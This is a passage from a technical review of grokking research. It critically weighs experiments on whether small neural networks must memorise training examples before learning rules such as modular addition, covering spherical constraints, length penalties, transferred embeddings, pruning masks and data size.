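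Yildirim doesn't report how long the spherical networks took to fit the permutations. If they needed 20,000 epochs, memorisation on addition might have been so slow that the networks found the rule first. If they needed 500, they could have memorised the addition pairs before generalising, and something else must have led them to the rule. Training the spherical network on addition pairs with random answers, at the same learning rate, would show which explanation is right.

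Yildirim attributes the failure on permutations to a mismatch between the sphere and the task. Numbers on a circle all lie at the same distance from its centre, which suits the sphere, whereas known solutions for permutations use more dimensions and group the permutations into families. This explanation is plausible but hard to separate from other causes. The bounded scores may have been too restrictive for this task, and a LayerNorm network with bounded outputs would have tested that. The runs may also have stopped too early, as the Hanoi group found for networks with a large weight norm. A version that fixed the sum of the absolute values in each vector instead of its length also failed on permutations. Testing this version on addition would be a useful control, because it limits the size of the vectors without placing them on a sphere.

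### Equal weights on all inputs

Yildirim's second change was to fix the attention weights. A transformer normally learns how much each position should draw on the others. Yildirim set all the scores behind these weights to zero, so that each of the three symbols always received a weight of one third. Equal weights are enough for modular addition, because the network can compute the answer from a plain sum of the input vectors.

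With equal attention weights, LayerNorm networks reached 100% test accuracy in all ten runs, as did spherical networks without weight decay. Spherical networks with weight decay did so in only six. Yildirim concludes that learned attention is an independent cause of the delay, since removing it let an ordinary LayerNorm network generalise at once.

The evidence for this is weaker than for the sphere. Yildirim reports the highest test accuracy each run reached within 20,000 epochs but gives no generalisation times. At the higher learning rate, LayerNorm networks with learned attention took 7,800 epochs on average to generalise, so a perfect score within 20,000 doesn't by itself show a speed-up. It would show one at the lower rate, where none of those networks generalised before epoch 32,800. The claim that the delay disappeared therefore depends on accuracy curves from a single random starting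 point. Yildirim also changed how long the optimiser averages past gradients in these experiments, so attention wasn't the only difference from the earlier networks.

Yildirim proposes that equal weights hide the order of a and b, which prevents the network from memorising 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as separate facts. The permutation results cast doubt on this. A network with no information about the order of its inputs must give the same answer for both orders, but the correct answers differ for about 94% of pairs of permutations. It could therefore answer at most about two thirds of the test pairs correctly. LayerNorm and RMSNorm networks with equal attention weights had mean accuracies of 99.1% and 99.7%, so some information about order must have survived, perhaps because the network marks each symbol's position before the averaging.

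Hiding the order of the inputs isn't enough to remove the delay. Manir and Rupa trained networks without attention that start by adding the two embeddings, which gives the same sum in either order, yet these networks still memorised first. In one set of five runs, they fitted their training pairs by step 2,000 and generalised between steps 42,000 and 56,000. They had less training data, a fifth of the pairs for p = 97, and a different optimiser, so the two results don't contradict each other. But equal attention weights alone can't explain the missing plateau.

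### Whether the phase was really absent

The sphere gives a large and consistent speed-up, but the evidence that training accuracy never ran ahead of test accuracy is much weaker, because Yildirim does not report when the networks fitted the training data. Yildirim states that the two accuracies rose together from the start, but for the sphere with learned attention the preprint plots only test accuracy, even in a close-up of the first 5,000 epochs. It plots both only for networks with equal attention weights, again from one starting point. Yildirim also writes in one passage that the constraint "dramatically" shortens the phase, but in others that it eliminates it.

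A short memorisation phase could easily have gone unnoticed. The fastest and slowest times are all multiples of 200 epochs, so Yildirim probably recorded accuracy at that interval. At the low learning rate, a network could have fitted its training pairs at epoch 1,000 and generalised at 2,400, and the gap would be almost invisible on a chart that runs to epoch 100,000. Yildirim has published the code, so anyone could settle this by rerunning it and recording training accuracy more often.

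Yildirim also does not report searching for a memorising circuit. The Fourier analysis is used to find the rule, not stored examples. Tracking Nanda and colleagues' excluded loss throughout training would reveal such a circuit, even one that formed early and then disappeared. Another option would be to add some wrong labels, as Doshi and colleagues did.

The sphere might also have supplied something that memorisation normally provides, because it guarantees that all internal vectors have equal length. In an ordinary network, this regularity may emerge only after the network has fitted its training examples and weight decay has reorganised the weights. If so, the sphere would replace the useful part of the memorisation phase, and the step hypothesis could still hold for ordinary networks. The sphere doesn't give the network the embeddings of the Fourier solution, but these added little when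 Yildirim set part of them in advance. Without weight decay at the low learning rate, they reduced the mean generalisation time only from 2,480 to 2,100 epochs.

Yildirim also chose the constraint to suit a solution that other researchers had already found. The result is no weaker as a counterexample, but we can infer less from it about tasks whose solution is unknown. The permutation networks show how bad the results of a poorly matched constraint can be.

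The timing results fit the obstacle hypothesis better than the side-effect hypothesis, because the spherical networks generalised about 5 to 23 times sooner, depending on the settings. But the sphere may also make the rule easier to learn, which would speed up generalisation whether or not memorisation delays it. The permutation result suggests an effect of this kind, since there the same constraint left memorisation intact and apparently made the rule harder to find.

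### A softer limit on length

If the sphere is fast because it fixes length, a softer constraint on length should also help. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh, ICML 2026) tested this by adding a penalty to the training loss without changing the architecture. It cites Yildirim's sphere as the strict version of the same idea.

For a layer with d neurons, the penalty is

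penalty = (length − √d)² / d

where "length" is the length of the vector of signals in that layer. With 512 neurons, the target length is about 22.6. A vector of length 30 has a penalty of about 0.11, which training multiplies by 0.05 before adding it to the loss. Longer vectors are possible, but they have to reduce the error enough to be worth the cost.

Tiwari and colleagues trained two-layer networks on modular addition and recorded when test accuracy passed 90% for good. They compared the penalty with strong weight decay, using five starting points for each setting. These are the average times in epochs for p = 97:

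| Share of pairs used for training | Strong weight decay | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9,000 | 1,320 |
| 50% | 15,540 | 2,460 |
| 40% | 33,320 | 6,680 |
| 30% | not within 50,000 | 26,980 |

The penalty made generalisation five to seven times faster wherever both methods succeeded, but the speed still depended strongly on the amount of data. Halving the training share from 60% to 30% made the penalised networks about 20 times slower. Yildirim's spherical transformers also trained on 30% of the pairs and needed 2,480 epochs or fewer on average, at lower learning rates. The networks and moduli differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the softer limit doesn't reproduce Yildirim's result when data are scarce. Tiwari and colleagues say the penalty accelerates the transition from memorisation to generalisation, and don't claim that it removes the memorisation phase.

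The speed-up depends on the comparison. In a transformer that already had LayerNorm, the penalty reduced the time to generalise only from 8,000 to 5,200 epochs, a factor of 1.5. With the penalty, a transformer with ten million weights learned three-digit addition in 9,800 steps instead of 22,500. The results for the two-layer network also contain an unexplained discrepancy. With half the pairs for p = 97, the penalised network generalised at epoch 2,460 in one comparison and at 6,167 in another that appears to use the same settings. Using the second figure would reduce the advantage over strong weight decay from 6.3 times to about 2.5.

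Raising the penalty's strength from 0.05 to 1 increased the generalisation time from 2,460 to 9,900 epochs, which complicates the case for the sphere. Tiwari and colleagues show mathematically that an infinitely strong penalty would keep the vectors on a sphere of fixed radius, so a stronger penalty should bring the network closer to Yildirim's design and make it generalise sooner. A strong penalty may be harder to optimise than a network that rescales its vectors directly. It's also possible that Yildirim's speed-up needs bounded outputs as well as fixed-length vectors, since the penalised networks could still raise their scores through the output weights.

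Tiwari and colleagues call their evidence correlational. The penalty limits length, but it also spreads the signals over more dimensions and leads to solutions that are less sensitive to small weight changes. The experiments don't separate these effects. *The Geometric Origin of Grokking* reaches a related conclusion. It introduces a training loss that pushes the vectors for different symbols apart, and identifies changes in their angles as the main driver of grokking.

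### Ordinary architectures compared

More ordinary differences in design have a smaller effect. Manir and Rupa compared a one-layer transformer with a four-layer network without attention, both trained on a fifth of the pairs for p = 97. The average delay was 50,800 steps for the transformer and 45,600 for the other network, a ratio of 1.11. An earlier version of the comparison gave a ratio of 2.18, which they attribute to poorly chosen settings for the transformer. They conclude that architecture isn't the main influence on grokking and that many reported differences between architectures come from the optimiser and regularisation.

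The comparison isn't fully matched, because the transformer used AdamW and the other network used plain gradient descent with momentum. The small gap also depends on the weight decay. When Manir and Rupa gave each network the weight decay that had worked best in a preliminary test, the ratio rose to 1.90. They attribute the rise to the transformer's poor setting in the first comparison, but its average delay was 50,800 steps in both. The ratio rose because the other network's delay fell to 26,800 steps. The size of the gap is uncertain, because each network had only five runs and the transformer's delay had a standard deviation of 38,700 steps. On multiplication, the ratio was 1.42.

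Weight decay had a much larger effect than the choice between the two architectures. At the lowest weight decay, only one of three runs without attention generalised, after a delay of 388,000 steps. Raising weight decay 20-fold reduced the delay to an average of about 25,000 steps, but doubling it again stopped the network from fitting even its training pairs. Other parts of the architecture can matter a good deal, even if attention makes little difference. With the same settings, networks with GELU neurons, a smooth alternative to ReLU, had an average delay of 45,600 steps, compared with 196,800 for ReLU.

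An apparent effect of depth has a similar explanation. Four-layer networks with 256 neurons per layer never generalised in five runs, and Manir and Rupa suggest that the networks could not escape an entrenched memorised solution. But none of these runs has a recorded fitting time, and they say elsewhere that the weight decay was too strong for such a network to memorise at all. With twice the width, a higher learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay, four-layer networks generalised in all five runs.

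None of this contradicts Yildirim's result, because neither of the main architectures fixed the length of its internal vectors or limited its scores. In all ten runs of the first comparison, the network fitted its training pairs by step 4,000 and generalised at step 32,000 or later. Adding or removing attention did not change that order.

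## Giving the network part of the solution in advance

The interventions on weights and architecture mostly left the network to find the rule by itself. Researchers have also given networks part of the rule, such as embeddings that already place the numbers on circles. If a network spends the plateau building such parts, a network that starts with them should generalise as soon as it fits its training examples.

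### Four ways to encode a number

Xu and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested this on their three-layer network for p = 113, encoding the input numbers in four ways.

| Encoding | How it represents the number 5 | Length of the list | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | a 1 in the place reserved for 5 and 0 everywhere else | 113 | memorises first, then a sharp transition |
| General text embedding | the output of an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers | 128 | memorises first, then a sharp transition |
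| Binary | 0000101 | 7 | test accuracy rises steadily |
| Fourier | the sines and cosines of its angle at seven frequencies | 14 | fits and generalises at the same time |

The one-hot code identifies each number but contains nothing about how the numbers are related. The text embedding contains general information about numbers, but apparently not in a form that helps with modular addition. With the Fourier encoding, the network starts with the angles and only has to learn to add them. It reached perfect test accuracy as soon as it fitted its training pairs.

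The encodings differ in length as well as content. The two that produced a sharp transition are longer lists than the two that did not. A short list may make individual pairs harder to tell apart, which would slow memorisation whatever the list encodes. Xu and colleagues did not test a Fourier encoding with the numbers shuffled, but a result on modular multiplication partly addresses this possibility. The binary code, also seven digits long in that task, did not remove the sharp transition, so a short encoding is not enough unless it also suits the task.

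Xu and colleagues also tuned the training settings separately for each encoding. The best learning rate for the Fourier encoding was ten times the best rate for the others, and its best weight decay was ten to fifty times lower. The comparison therefore shows how well each encoding can do at its best settings, but doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding. The low weight decay fits the usual account of the plateau, in which weight decay moves the network away from a memorised solution. A network that never settles on such a solution needs little weight decay.

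### Taking the embedding from a smaller network

For most tasks nobody knows a good encoding in advance. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed GrokTransfer, which obtains one from a smaller network in two steps:

1. Train a small network on the same training examples until it does clearly better than chance on new ones. For modular addition, this network has 16 neurons and represents each number by a list of just 4 numbers.
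2. Start the large network with the small network's embeddings. If the large network needs lists of 128 numbers, multiply the 113 × 4 table of embeddings by a random 4 × 128 matrix. Then train everything, including both parts of this product.

The small network can help without solving the task itself. An eight-layer transformer generalised with little delay after it received embeddings from a small network that had reached only 30% test accuracy. Training both networks took about 74 seconds of computing time, compared with 393 for the transformer alone. With a two-layer transformer, test accuracy reached 95% 46 epochs after training accuracy did, so GrokTransfer left a short memorisation phase.

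To analyse the method mathematically, Xu and colleagues used a simpler task based on XOR, a logical operation that is true when two values differ. Each input is a list of 80,000 numbers. The first two are +1 or −1, and their product is the right answer. The other 79,998 are noise, each +0.05 or −0.05, and together they make up about 99% of the squared length of the input. This makes the examples easy to memorise, because each has a unique pattern of noise. A network with 2,048 neurons fitted 400 training examples by epoch 5 and generalised at around epoch 80.

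A network with three neurons cannot get more than 75% of new examples right. Its ReLU neurons have no constant term, so a neuron that responds to an input x gives zero for the mirror image −x. But x and −x have the same answer, since the two changes of sign cancel out. If that answer is +1, the network needs two neurons that push its output up, one for x and one for −x. Changing the sign of only the first number turns the answer into −1, and this new input and its mirror image need two neurons that push the output down. Getting all four inputs right therefore takes four neurons, so a network with three must get at least one of them wrong.

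In training, the three neurons learned three of the four sign patterns, such as (−1, 1), and largely ignored the noise. The large network can use these patterns better than the small one could. If we multiply the input by the three patterns (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), we get three new coordinates:

| First two numbers of the input | Right answer | New coordinates, without noise |
|---|---|---|
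| 1, 1 | +1 | (0, 0, −2) |
| −1, −1 | +1 | (0, 0, 2) |
| −1, 1 | −1 | (2, −2, 0) |
| 1, −1 | −1 | (−2, 2, 0) |

The missing pattern (1, 1) is the negative of the third pattern, so a large network can recover it. Xu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a large network given these coordinates fits all its training examples after one training step and makes almost no errors on new ones. One pattern would not be enough, because inputs with each answer would then lie on both sides of zero.

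The theorem assumes that the small network has already learned three patterns and suppressed most of the noise. Xu and colleagues observed this in experiments but did not derive it. The new coordinates also remove most of the noise that made memorising easy. Training examples with the same first two numbers end up close together, so the large network can hardly distinguish them. It skips the memorisation phase because it has received most of the solution and lost most of the information needed to memorise individual examples.

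### Whether the small network memorised instead

The large network may have avoided memorisation only because the small network had already gone through it. The 75% limit on the XOR task doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to new examples. With 400 training examples in 80,000 dimensions, some weighted sum of the inputs almost certainly gives the right answer for every training example, whatever the answers are. Two ReLU neurons with opposite weights can compute this sum, so even the three-neuron network could have memorised its entire training set. Xu and colleagues also report that the small network went through a sudden transition near epoch 100, later than the large network did without GrokTransfer. On this task, GrokTransfer seems to have moved the delay to a network that takes less compute to train.

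On sparse parity, too, Xu and colleagues state that the small network generalised after a delay, while the large network that inherited its first layer improved continuously. The small network had about 900 weights and 1,000 training examples with two possible answers each, so it could plausibly have stored most of the answers.

Modular addition may be different, because the small network there had fewer than 2,400 weights and about 3,190 training pairs. Storing one of 113 possible answers takes about 6.8 bits, so a complete lookup table would need around nine bits per weight, which is probably more than the network can hold. If so, it could not have fitted its training set without learning at least part of the rule, and its embeddings did not come from a network that had first memorised everything. It could still have memorised some pairs, and training the same network on random answers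 would show how many it can store.

### Masks from networks that have already generalised

A network can also be given a pattern of connections without any trained weights. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) trained a network until it generalised, then marked the largest 40% of its weights to keep, a selection called a mask. They reset all the weights to their original random values, deleted the unmarked ones, and trained the network again. The idea comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large random network contains small subnetworks that happen to be well suited to learning a task.

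On modular addition with p = 67, test accuracy in the masked network rose at almost the same time as training accuracy. Masks also led to earlier generalisation in transformers and on several other tasks, including sparse parity and handwritten digit recognition. Deleting more weights made the network fit its training examples later, so the gap between fitting and generalising shrank partly because fitting was slower. But the masked networks also generalised sooner, which slower fitting can't explain.

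Minegishi and colleagues compared the masked network with two kinds of control. The first kept all its connections but had the same starting weight norm as the masked network. The second had equally many weights deleted, chosen either at random or by one of three standard methods that don't need a trained network. Both kinds generalised much later than the masked network, so the benefit came from which connections remained. These comparisons used three random starting points.

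The mask contains a lot of information about the solution. It specifies which of the network's roughly 115,000 weights to keep, based on a network that had already learned the rule. The connections it keeps follow the periodic pattern of the Fourier solution. After 2,000 epochs, the masked network's neurons were already clearly periodic, while those of the ordinary network still looked random. Every successful mask came from a run that memorised before it generalised, so the experiment can't show that a network could get such a mask without memorising.

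In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues started from a network that had memorised its training examples and searched for connections to delete, without changing the remaining weights. Test accuracy reached 92% on average. Memorisation may not have built a hidden generalising circuit, though, because earlier work that they cite used the same search method to find subnetworks that perform well inside networks with random weights. Running the search on the untrained network would show whether memorisation had contributed anything.

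*Knowledge distillation*, in which one network learns from the outputs of another, can also carry over the results of an earlier run. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi used it to make networks generalise on a new dataset too small for ordinary grokking. The teacher network had already grokked on related data, so this method also depends on a completed grokking run.

### Grouping examples by the right rule and by wrong ones

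Masks and embeddings give a network parts that already work. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, instead pushed the network during training to arrange its internal vectors in a certain way. This method can also push equally hard towards a wrong arrangement, a kind of control that most of these experiments lack.

The network was a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation, trained on 30% of the pairs for p = 97. Howe divided the training pairs into groups and added a second loss that rewards the network for giving similar internal vectors to pairs in the same group. For a pair i and another member q of its group, this loss is

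−log [ exp(similarity of i and q / 0.1) / sum of exp(similarity of i and a / 0.1) over all other pairs a ]

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If pair i has one partner and there are two other pairs, the loss is 1.10 when all three are equally similar to i. It falls to about 0.01 when the partner's similarity to i is 0.5 and the others' is 0.

Howe compared three groupings:

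- By the true sum. 3 + 6 belongs with 90 + 16, because both give 9. The network already receives this information through the right answers, but the added loss requires a particular internal arrangement.
- By the difference. The pair (3, 6) belongs with (10, 13), because a − b is −3 in both. This is the wrong rule for addition, but a network can compute it from the same sines and cosines.
- At random, with groups of the same sizes as for the true sum.

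Grouping by the true sum made the weight norm two to three times as large, so Howe recorded the norm throughout those runs and ran a further control, which had no added loss but was forced to match the recorded norm as it trained. All runs lasted up to 50,000 epochs.

| Added loss | Runs that generalised | Median generalisation time (epochs) | Fastest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 19,950 | 5,500 |
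| True sum, strength 0.1 | 8 of 10 | 28,725 | 5,100 |
| True sum, strength 0.3 | 6 of 10 | 33,325 | 2,850 |
| True sum, strength 1 | 8 of 10 | 24,400 | 2,000 |
| Difference, all strengths | 14 of 15 | 25,200 | 12,950 |
| Random groups, all strengths | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| None, with the norm of the true-sum runs | 0 of 15 | – | – |

Networks generalised in 22 of 30 runs for the true sum and in none of 20 for random groups, a difference too large to be an accident. The network seems able to generalise under pressure towards a wrong rule if it can satisfy that pressure with the features it needs for addition. In the runs with the copied norm, the network became extremely confident in its memorised answers and stopped improving. An increase in the norm therefore can't explain why networks generalised with the true grouping, because it made generalising harder.

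Howe concludes that the delay is the time a network needs to form the right internal structure. The evidence for this is weaker on timing than on whether networks generalise at all. All 10 ordinary runs generalised, but 8 of the 30 true-sum runs did not, and at two of the three strengths the true grouping usually slowed training. At full strength, the typical run was 1.25 times as fast as ordinary training from the same starting point, and the best was 2.75 times as fast. If the plateau were only the time needed to arrange the vectors by sum, direct pressure towards that arrangement should have helped more.

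Howe attributes the mixed results to a race between two effects of the added loss. It helps the network form the right groups, but it also increases the weight norm, and a large norm slows learning. The runs that formed their groups early generalised early. The others had not generalised by the end of training, though they were still learning slowly, and in one, test accuracy had risen to 28%.

### A test of forced memorisation

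The random grouping is unusual among experiments on grokking because it forces the network to memorise more. No rule connects the members of a random group, so the network can bring them together only by memorising which group each pair belongs to. With the grouping loss at full strength, the network took between 10,000 and 15,000 epochs to fit the ordinary training answers, compared with a few hundred without an added loss. Test accuracy stayed at or below 2%.

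This result supports the obstacle hypothesis less strongly than it appears to, because the random grouping did more than add things to memorise. Throughout training, it pushed the internal vectors from which the network produces its answers into random groups, which conflicts with arranging them by sum. It also increased the weight norm, and the runs with the copied norm show that a large norm alone can prevent generalisation within 50,000 epochs. Repeating the random grouping with the norm held at its ordinary level would separate the two effects.

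The networks that Doshi and colleagues forced to memorise wrong labels still learned the rule. Those networks could store the exceptions in largely separate neurons, an option that Howe's random grouping greatly restricted.

A follow-up experiment supports this reading. In *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, Howe (2026) grouped the training pairs by size. For example, 23 + 57 and 28 + 51 belong together because both have a first number in the twenties and a second in the fifties. A network can learn these groups without memorising individual pairs, yet only 1 of 15 runs generalised, about as few as with random groups. Pressure towards an unsuitable arrangement can therefore block generalisation even when learning that arrangement requires no memorisation, so the failure with random groups is not clear evidence against memorisation.

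Howe argues that magnitude bands need different features from the Fourier solution, whereas differences need the same ones. This is plausible, although the features for bands are not entirely different, since a circle with a stride of one also places neighbouring numbers side by side. Several of the unsuccessful runs had reached substantial test accuracy by the end of training, so the bands may have delayed generalisation far beyond that point without preventing it.

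### How little information is enough

The true sum gives the network the complete grouping that the task requires. Howe also tried a much smaller hint, pairing each training example only with its reversed version, such as 3 + 5 with 5 + 3. This requires knowing that order doesn't matter, but not knowing any answers. Only 31% of the training examples had their partner in the training set, yet all 15 runs generalised, typically 2.7 times as fast as ordinary runs from the same starting points.

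Telling the network that order does not matter gives it only part of the solution, because many operations other than addition also ignore order. Manir and Rupa's networks ignored order and still went through a memorisation phase. With a speed-up of 2.7 times, a typical run in Howe's experiments would still have thousands of epochs between fitting and generalising, if fitting still took only a few hundred.

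The timing of the hint also mattered. When Howe used the added loss to group examples by their true sum for only the first 2,000 epochs, all 10 runs generalised, again typically 2.7 times as fast as ordinary training. With the same loss applied throughout training, 8 of 10 runs generalised, with a speed-up of 1.25 times. With it applied from epoch 2,000 to 4,000, all 10 runs generalised, with a speed-up of 2.1 times. The hint helped somewhat more when given early, but it could still help networks that had probably already memorised their training pairs. Removing the loss after a short time also limits how much it can inflate the weight norm.

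The largest speed-ups came from controlling the norm directly. With grouping by the true sum and the norm held at 45, all 10 runs generalised, typically 8.6 times as fast as ordinary training. A norm of 45 is close to where ordinary runs settle after they have generalised. Howe first presented this result as a success for the combination, but the follow-up corrects this. Ordinary training with the norm held at 45 was just as fast, so at this norm the speed-up came from holding the norm there rather than from the grouping.

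The grouping did make the choice of norm less critical. Raising the norm by 10 made generalisation only 1.22 times slower with the grouping, but at least 31 times slower without it, which is consistent with the exponential slowdown that Truong and colleagues had found. Below a norm of about 35 to 40, however, networks with the added loss got stuck, while ordinary training generalised within hundreds of epochs. Giving the network the right structure is therefore not always better than letting it find that structure under a suitable norm.

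Both papers are preprints by a single author, and many of the comparisons are small. The follow-up has between 3 and 15 runs per setting, and only 3 for each value of the clamped norm. All the modular arithmetic experiments use the same prime and training fraction. The main contrast also appeared on multiplication, where all 5 ordinary runs generalised and none of the 5 with random groups did. Howe has also tested and corrected earlier claims, which makes the results more credible. Still, an independent replication would be more valuable than further variants.

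### Structure without task content

Howe argues that controlling the geometry of the internal vectors is not enough unless the content is right. This seems correct for the grouping loss, because the three groupings impose the same kind of geometry but have very different results. It does not hold for every geometric intervention, since Tiwari and colleagues' penalty on the length of internal vectors made generalisation several times faster while containing nothing about addition.

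The repulsion loss in *The Geometric Origin of Grokking*, presented at ICML 2026, is another example. It pushes the vectors for different symbols apart without specifying which symbols should end up close together. It needs no extra data or change to the network, and it reportedly increased the share of runs that generalised on both mathematical and language tasks, including runs that would otherwise never have generalised. The loss doesn't contain the rule, so the network still has to learn it.

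*How to Tame Grokking* (2026) links such speed-ups to a fall in the number of dimensions that the network's internal vectors effectively use. In ordinary training on modular addition, this number changed in a few abrupt steps, mainly in the deeper layers, at about the time the network generalised. Interventions that made the network generalise sooner also made the number fall sooner. The fall could be a cause of generalisation or just part of the internal change that occurs as the network learns the rule.

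### Is memorisation replaceable or idle?

Nearly all of these results are compatible with the step hypothesis. If memorising normally helps a network arrange its embeddings on circles, a network that starts with circular embeddings does not need to memorise. Xu and colleagues' result with the Fourier encoding therefore shows that memorisation can be replaced, but leaves open whether it normally helps.

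If a network with hand-made Fourier embeddings generalises without memorising, that is enough to refute the claim that no network can generalise without memorising first. A network that starts from random weights might still need to memorise in order to find good embeddings, and this narrower claim is the one that matters for ordinary training.

For the narrower claim, it matters where the supplied part came from. The Fourier embeddings come from mathematics and not from a trained network, so no memorisation went into them, but they leave the network little to learn. The masks came from networks that had already memorised and then generalised. GrokTransfer on modular addition comes closest to a counterexample, because its embeddings came from a network that started with random weights and was probably too small to memorise all its training pairs. The hints that supply least, such as the reversed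 pairs, shorten the delay but do not seem to remove it.

Some transfer experiments test the step hypothesis more directly. If memorising leaves useful parts behind, a new network should benefit from parts taken from one that has memorised but not yet generalised. Minegishi and colleagues took masks every 2,000 epochs and found that those from before epoch 25,000 did not lead to full generalisation. The higher the original network's test accuracy when they took a mask, the better the mask worked. Xu and colleagues found something similar when they extracted embeddings from their small network at eight points between epochs 100 and 2,000. The large network reached near-perfect test accuracy with little delay only if the small one had already grokked.

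In both experiments, the useful parts appeared along with generalisation, and memorisation alone had not produced them in a form that another network could use. This counts against the idea that memorising builds the embeddings or selects the connections needed to compute the rule. Memorisation could still help indirectly, for example by lowering the training error so that weight decay can reorganise the weights. These experiments could not detect this kind of help, because it would leave nothing in the memorised network to transfer.

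## Changing the data, the model size and the task

Ready-made embeddings, masks or hints may give a network what it would otherwise have gained from memorisation. Changing the amount of data, the size of the network or the task avoids this problem, because the network still has to find the whole rule by itself. Under some of these conditions the memorisation phase disappears, and on some tasks the network memorises only after it generalises.

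### More training examples

Nanda and colleagues repeated their modular addition run with different shares of the possible pairs and with a larger modulus.

| Modulus | Share used for training | Number of pairs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 10–20% | 1,300–2,600 | memorised, did not generalise within 40,000 steps |
| 113 | 30–50% | 3,800–6,400 | generalised after a delay, sooner with more data |
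| 113 | 60–90% | 7,700–11,500 | generalised at once |
| 401 | 5–10% | 8,000–16,100 | memorised, never generalised |
| 401 | 20–30% | 32,200–48,200 | generalised at once |

"At once" means that training and test loss fell sharply together, some way into training. For p = 113, the training loss fell at about the same rate whatever share of the data the networks trained on, so the memorisation phase disappeared because the networks generalised sooner. With small starting weights, the gap closed mainly because the networks fitted their training examples later.

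The networks that skipped the memorisation phase learned the usual rule. In three of the four networks trained on 60% to 90% of the pairs, the waves of the Fourier solution accounted for over 96% of the variation in the answer scores. In the fourth, trained on 80% of the pairs, they accounted for only 64%.

The outcome doesn't depend only on the number of examples, since 16,000 pairs were too few for p = 401 and 3,800 were enough for p = 113. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a large training set favours the rule from the start, which fits the critical dataset size of Varma and colleagues. A result for p = 53 is also consistent with this. The training set had only about 840 pairs, so a small lookup table was enough to fit it. The networks never generalised with the usual weight decay of 1, but they did after a delay when it was raised to 5.

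In Kataria's formula, which covers training shares from 30% to 97%, generalisation time is inversely proportional to the share raised to the power 2.04. By this formula, generalisation is about 11 times faster at 97% than at 30%. Each step used the whole training set, however, so doubling the data cuts the number of steps to roughly a quarter but doubles the examples processed in each step. The total number of examples processed before the model generalises therefore falls by roughly half. The exponent was similar for addition modulo 113 (1.95) and division modulo 97 (2.12), and stayed between 1.88 and 2.15 when Kataria varied the accuracy threshold from 85% to 99%.

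The formula predicts the generalisation time, not the delay, so it can't show the share at which the memorisation phase ends. Kataria also fitted it only to the 297 runs that generalised. Of the other 87, 59 had not generalised after 150,000 steps and 28 broke down during training. Failures were most common with weak weight decay. Fewer than 60% of runs generalised at a value of 0.1, while nearly all did at 1 or above. Leaving out the slowest runs probably makes the formula understate how much scarce data and weak weight decay slow generalisation. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers, and most settings had a single random starting point.

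More data makes the rule easier to find, but it doesn't stop a network from storing examples. A network that generalises at once when trained on 60% of the table may still contain a memorising circuit. The networks that Doshi and colleagues trained on wrong labels contained one. Storing examples is useless only if they never repeat during training.

### New examples at every step

If every training step uses examples the network has not seen before, memorising an answer doesn't help, because the same example won't come up again. Training and test accuracy then measure the same thing, so no gap between them is expected. The important result is whether the network learns the rule at all.

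Nanda and colleagues tried this on three tasks, and compared each with training on a small fixed set.

| Task | New examples at every step | Fixed training set |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two five-digit numbers | learned in several sudden improvements | 700 examples: grokking |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | learned in one sudden improvement | 512 examples: grokking |
| Finding the one symbol numbered 10 or higher | learned in one sudden improvement | 512 examples: grokking |

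There are ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so almost no pair appeared twice in the addition network's training data. The network learned the six digits of the answer at different times. The error began to drop around step 150 for one digit and around step 270 for another.

The repeated sequences show why learning can be sudden without any memorisation. Each input is a random string of symbols in which one stretch occurs twice, such as 4 9 2 7 5 9 2 7. At the second 9, the network can predict the 2 by finding the earlier 9 and copying the symbol after it. A transformer does this in two parts. One part marks every symbol with the symbol before it, and a second part searches for the mark that matches the current symbol. The second part can't work without these marks, and because the symbols are random, the marks don't improve any prediction until the second part can use them.

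At the start, then, training puts little pressure on the network to build either part. Nanda and colleagues speculate that a random network already contains rough versions of both. Each small improvement in one makes the other more useful, so both improve at an increasing rate. The error curve would then show a plateau followed by a sudden drop.

These runs are strong evidence against the claim that a network must memorise a training set before it can generalise. The networks started from random weights and received only questions and answers, and a lookup table would not have helped them. Each update could still be considered a brief form of storage, because it pushes the network towards the right answers for the current examples. But on five-digit addition, these traces could not add up to a table that answers later questions unless they already contained part of the rule. Networks may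 still need to store some facts. The third task, for example, can be solved by learning ten separate associations, one for each symbol from 10 to 19.

Sparse parity shows the same pattern, and here theory explains the plateau. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) found that many kinds of network learn this task abruptly. The network has to find the few positions that decide the answer, and with 3 positions out of 40 there are 9,880 possibilities. A wrong choice of positions agrees with the right answer on about half of all strings, so 30 strings are almost always enough to rule out every wrong choice. The task therefore needs little data, but searching for the right positions is hard. On small versions of the task, with k relevant positions among n, the time to learn grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, close to the known theoretical minimum for this kind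 of training.

Barak and colleagues show that the network makes gradual progress during the plateau rather than searching at random for the right positions. The average update to the weights, taken over all possible strings, is slightly different for the relevant positions than for the others. Training gradually amplifies this difference, but this progress doesn't show in the error until the relevant weights are large enough. Because the average covers all possible strings, this mechanism doesn't depend on storing any particular ones.

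Merrill and colleagues observed grokking on the same task with a fixed set of 1,000 strings. Comparing the two cases suggests that a plateau in test accuracy can be the time a network needs to find the rule. When the training set is small, the network can also memorise the examples in the meantime. This supports the side-effect hypothesis and counts against the strongest version of the obstacle hypothesis, in which the memorised solution causes the whole plateau.

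However, training on new examples both makes memorisation useless and gives the network far more information about the rule. A network with only 700 sums might still need to memorise them to make progress, for instance because a low training error lets weight decay reorganise the weights. The runs with unlimited data can't rule this out.

### Networks of different sizes

A network that is too small can't memorise all its training examples. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) asked whether networks start to memorise before they generalise as soon as they are large enough. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the pairs for modular division. They also trained the same transformers on random data to measure how quickly they memorise.

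Song and Ye first measured capacity, the amount of information a network can store. A network stores log₂ V bits about an example if it is certain of the right answer among V possible ones, and nothing if it guesses uniformly. They trained small transformers on random datasets of increasing size and recorded the most information each transformer stored. This maximum grew by about 0.785 bits per additional weight.

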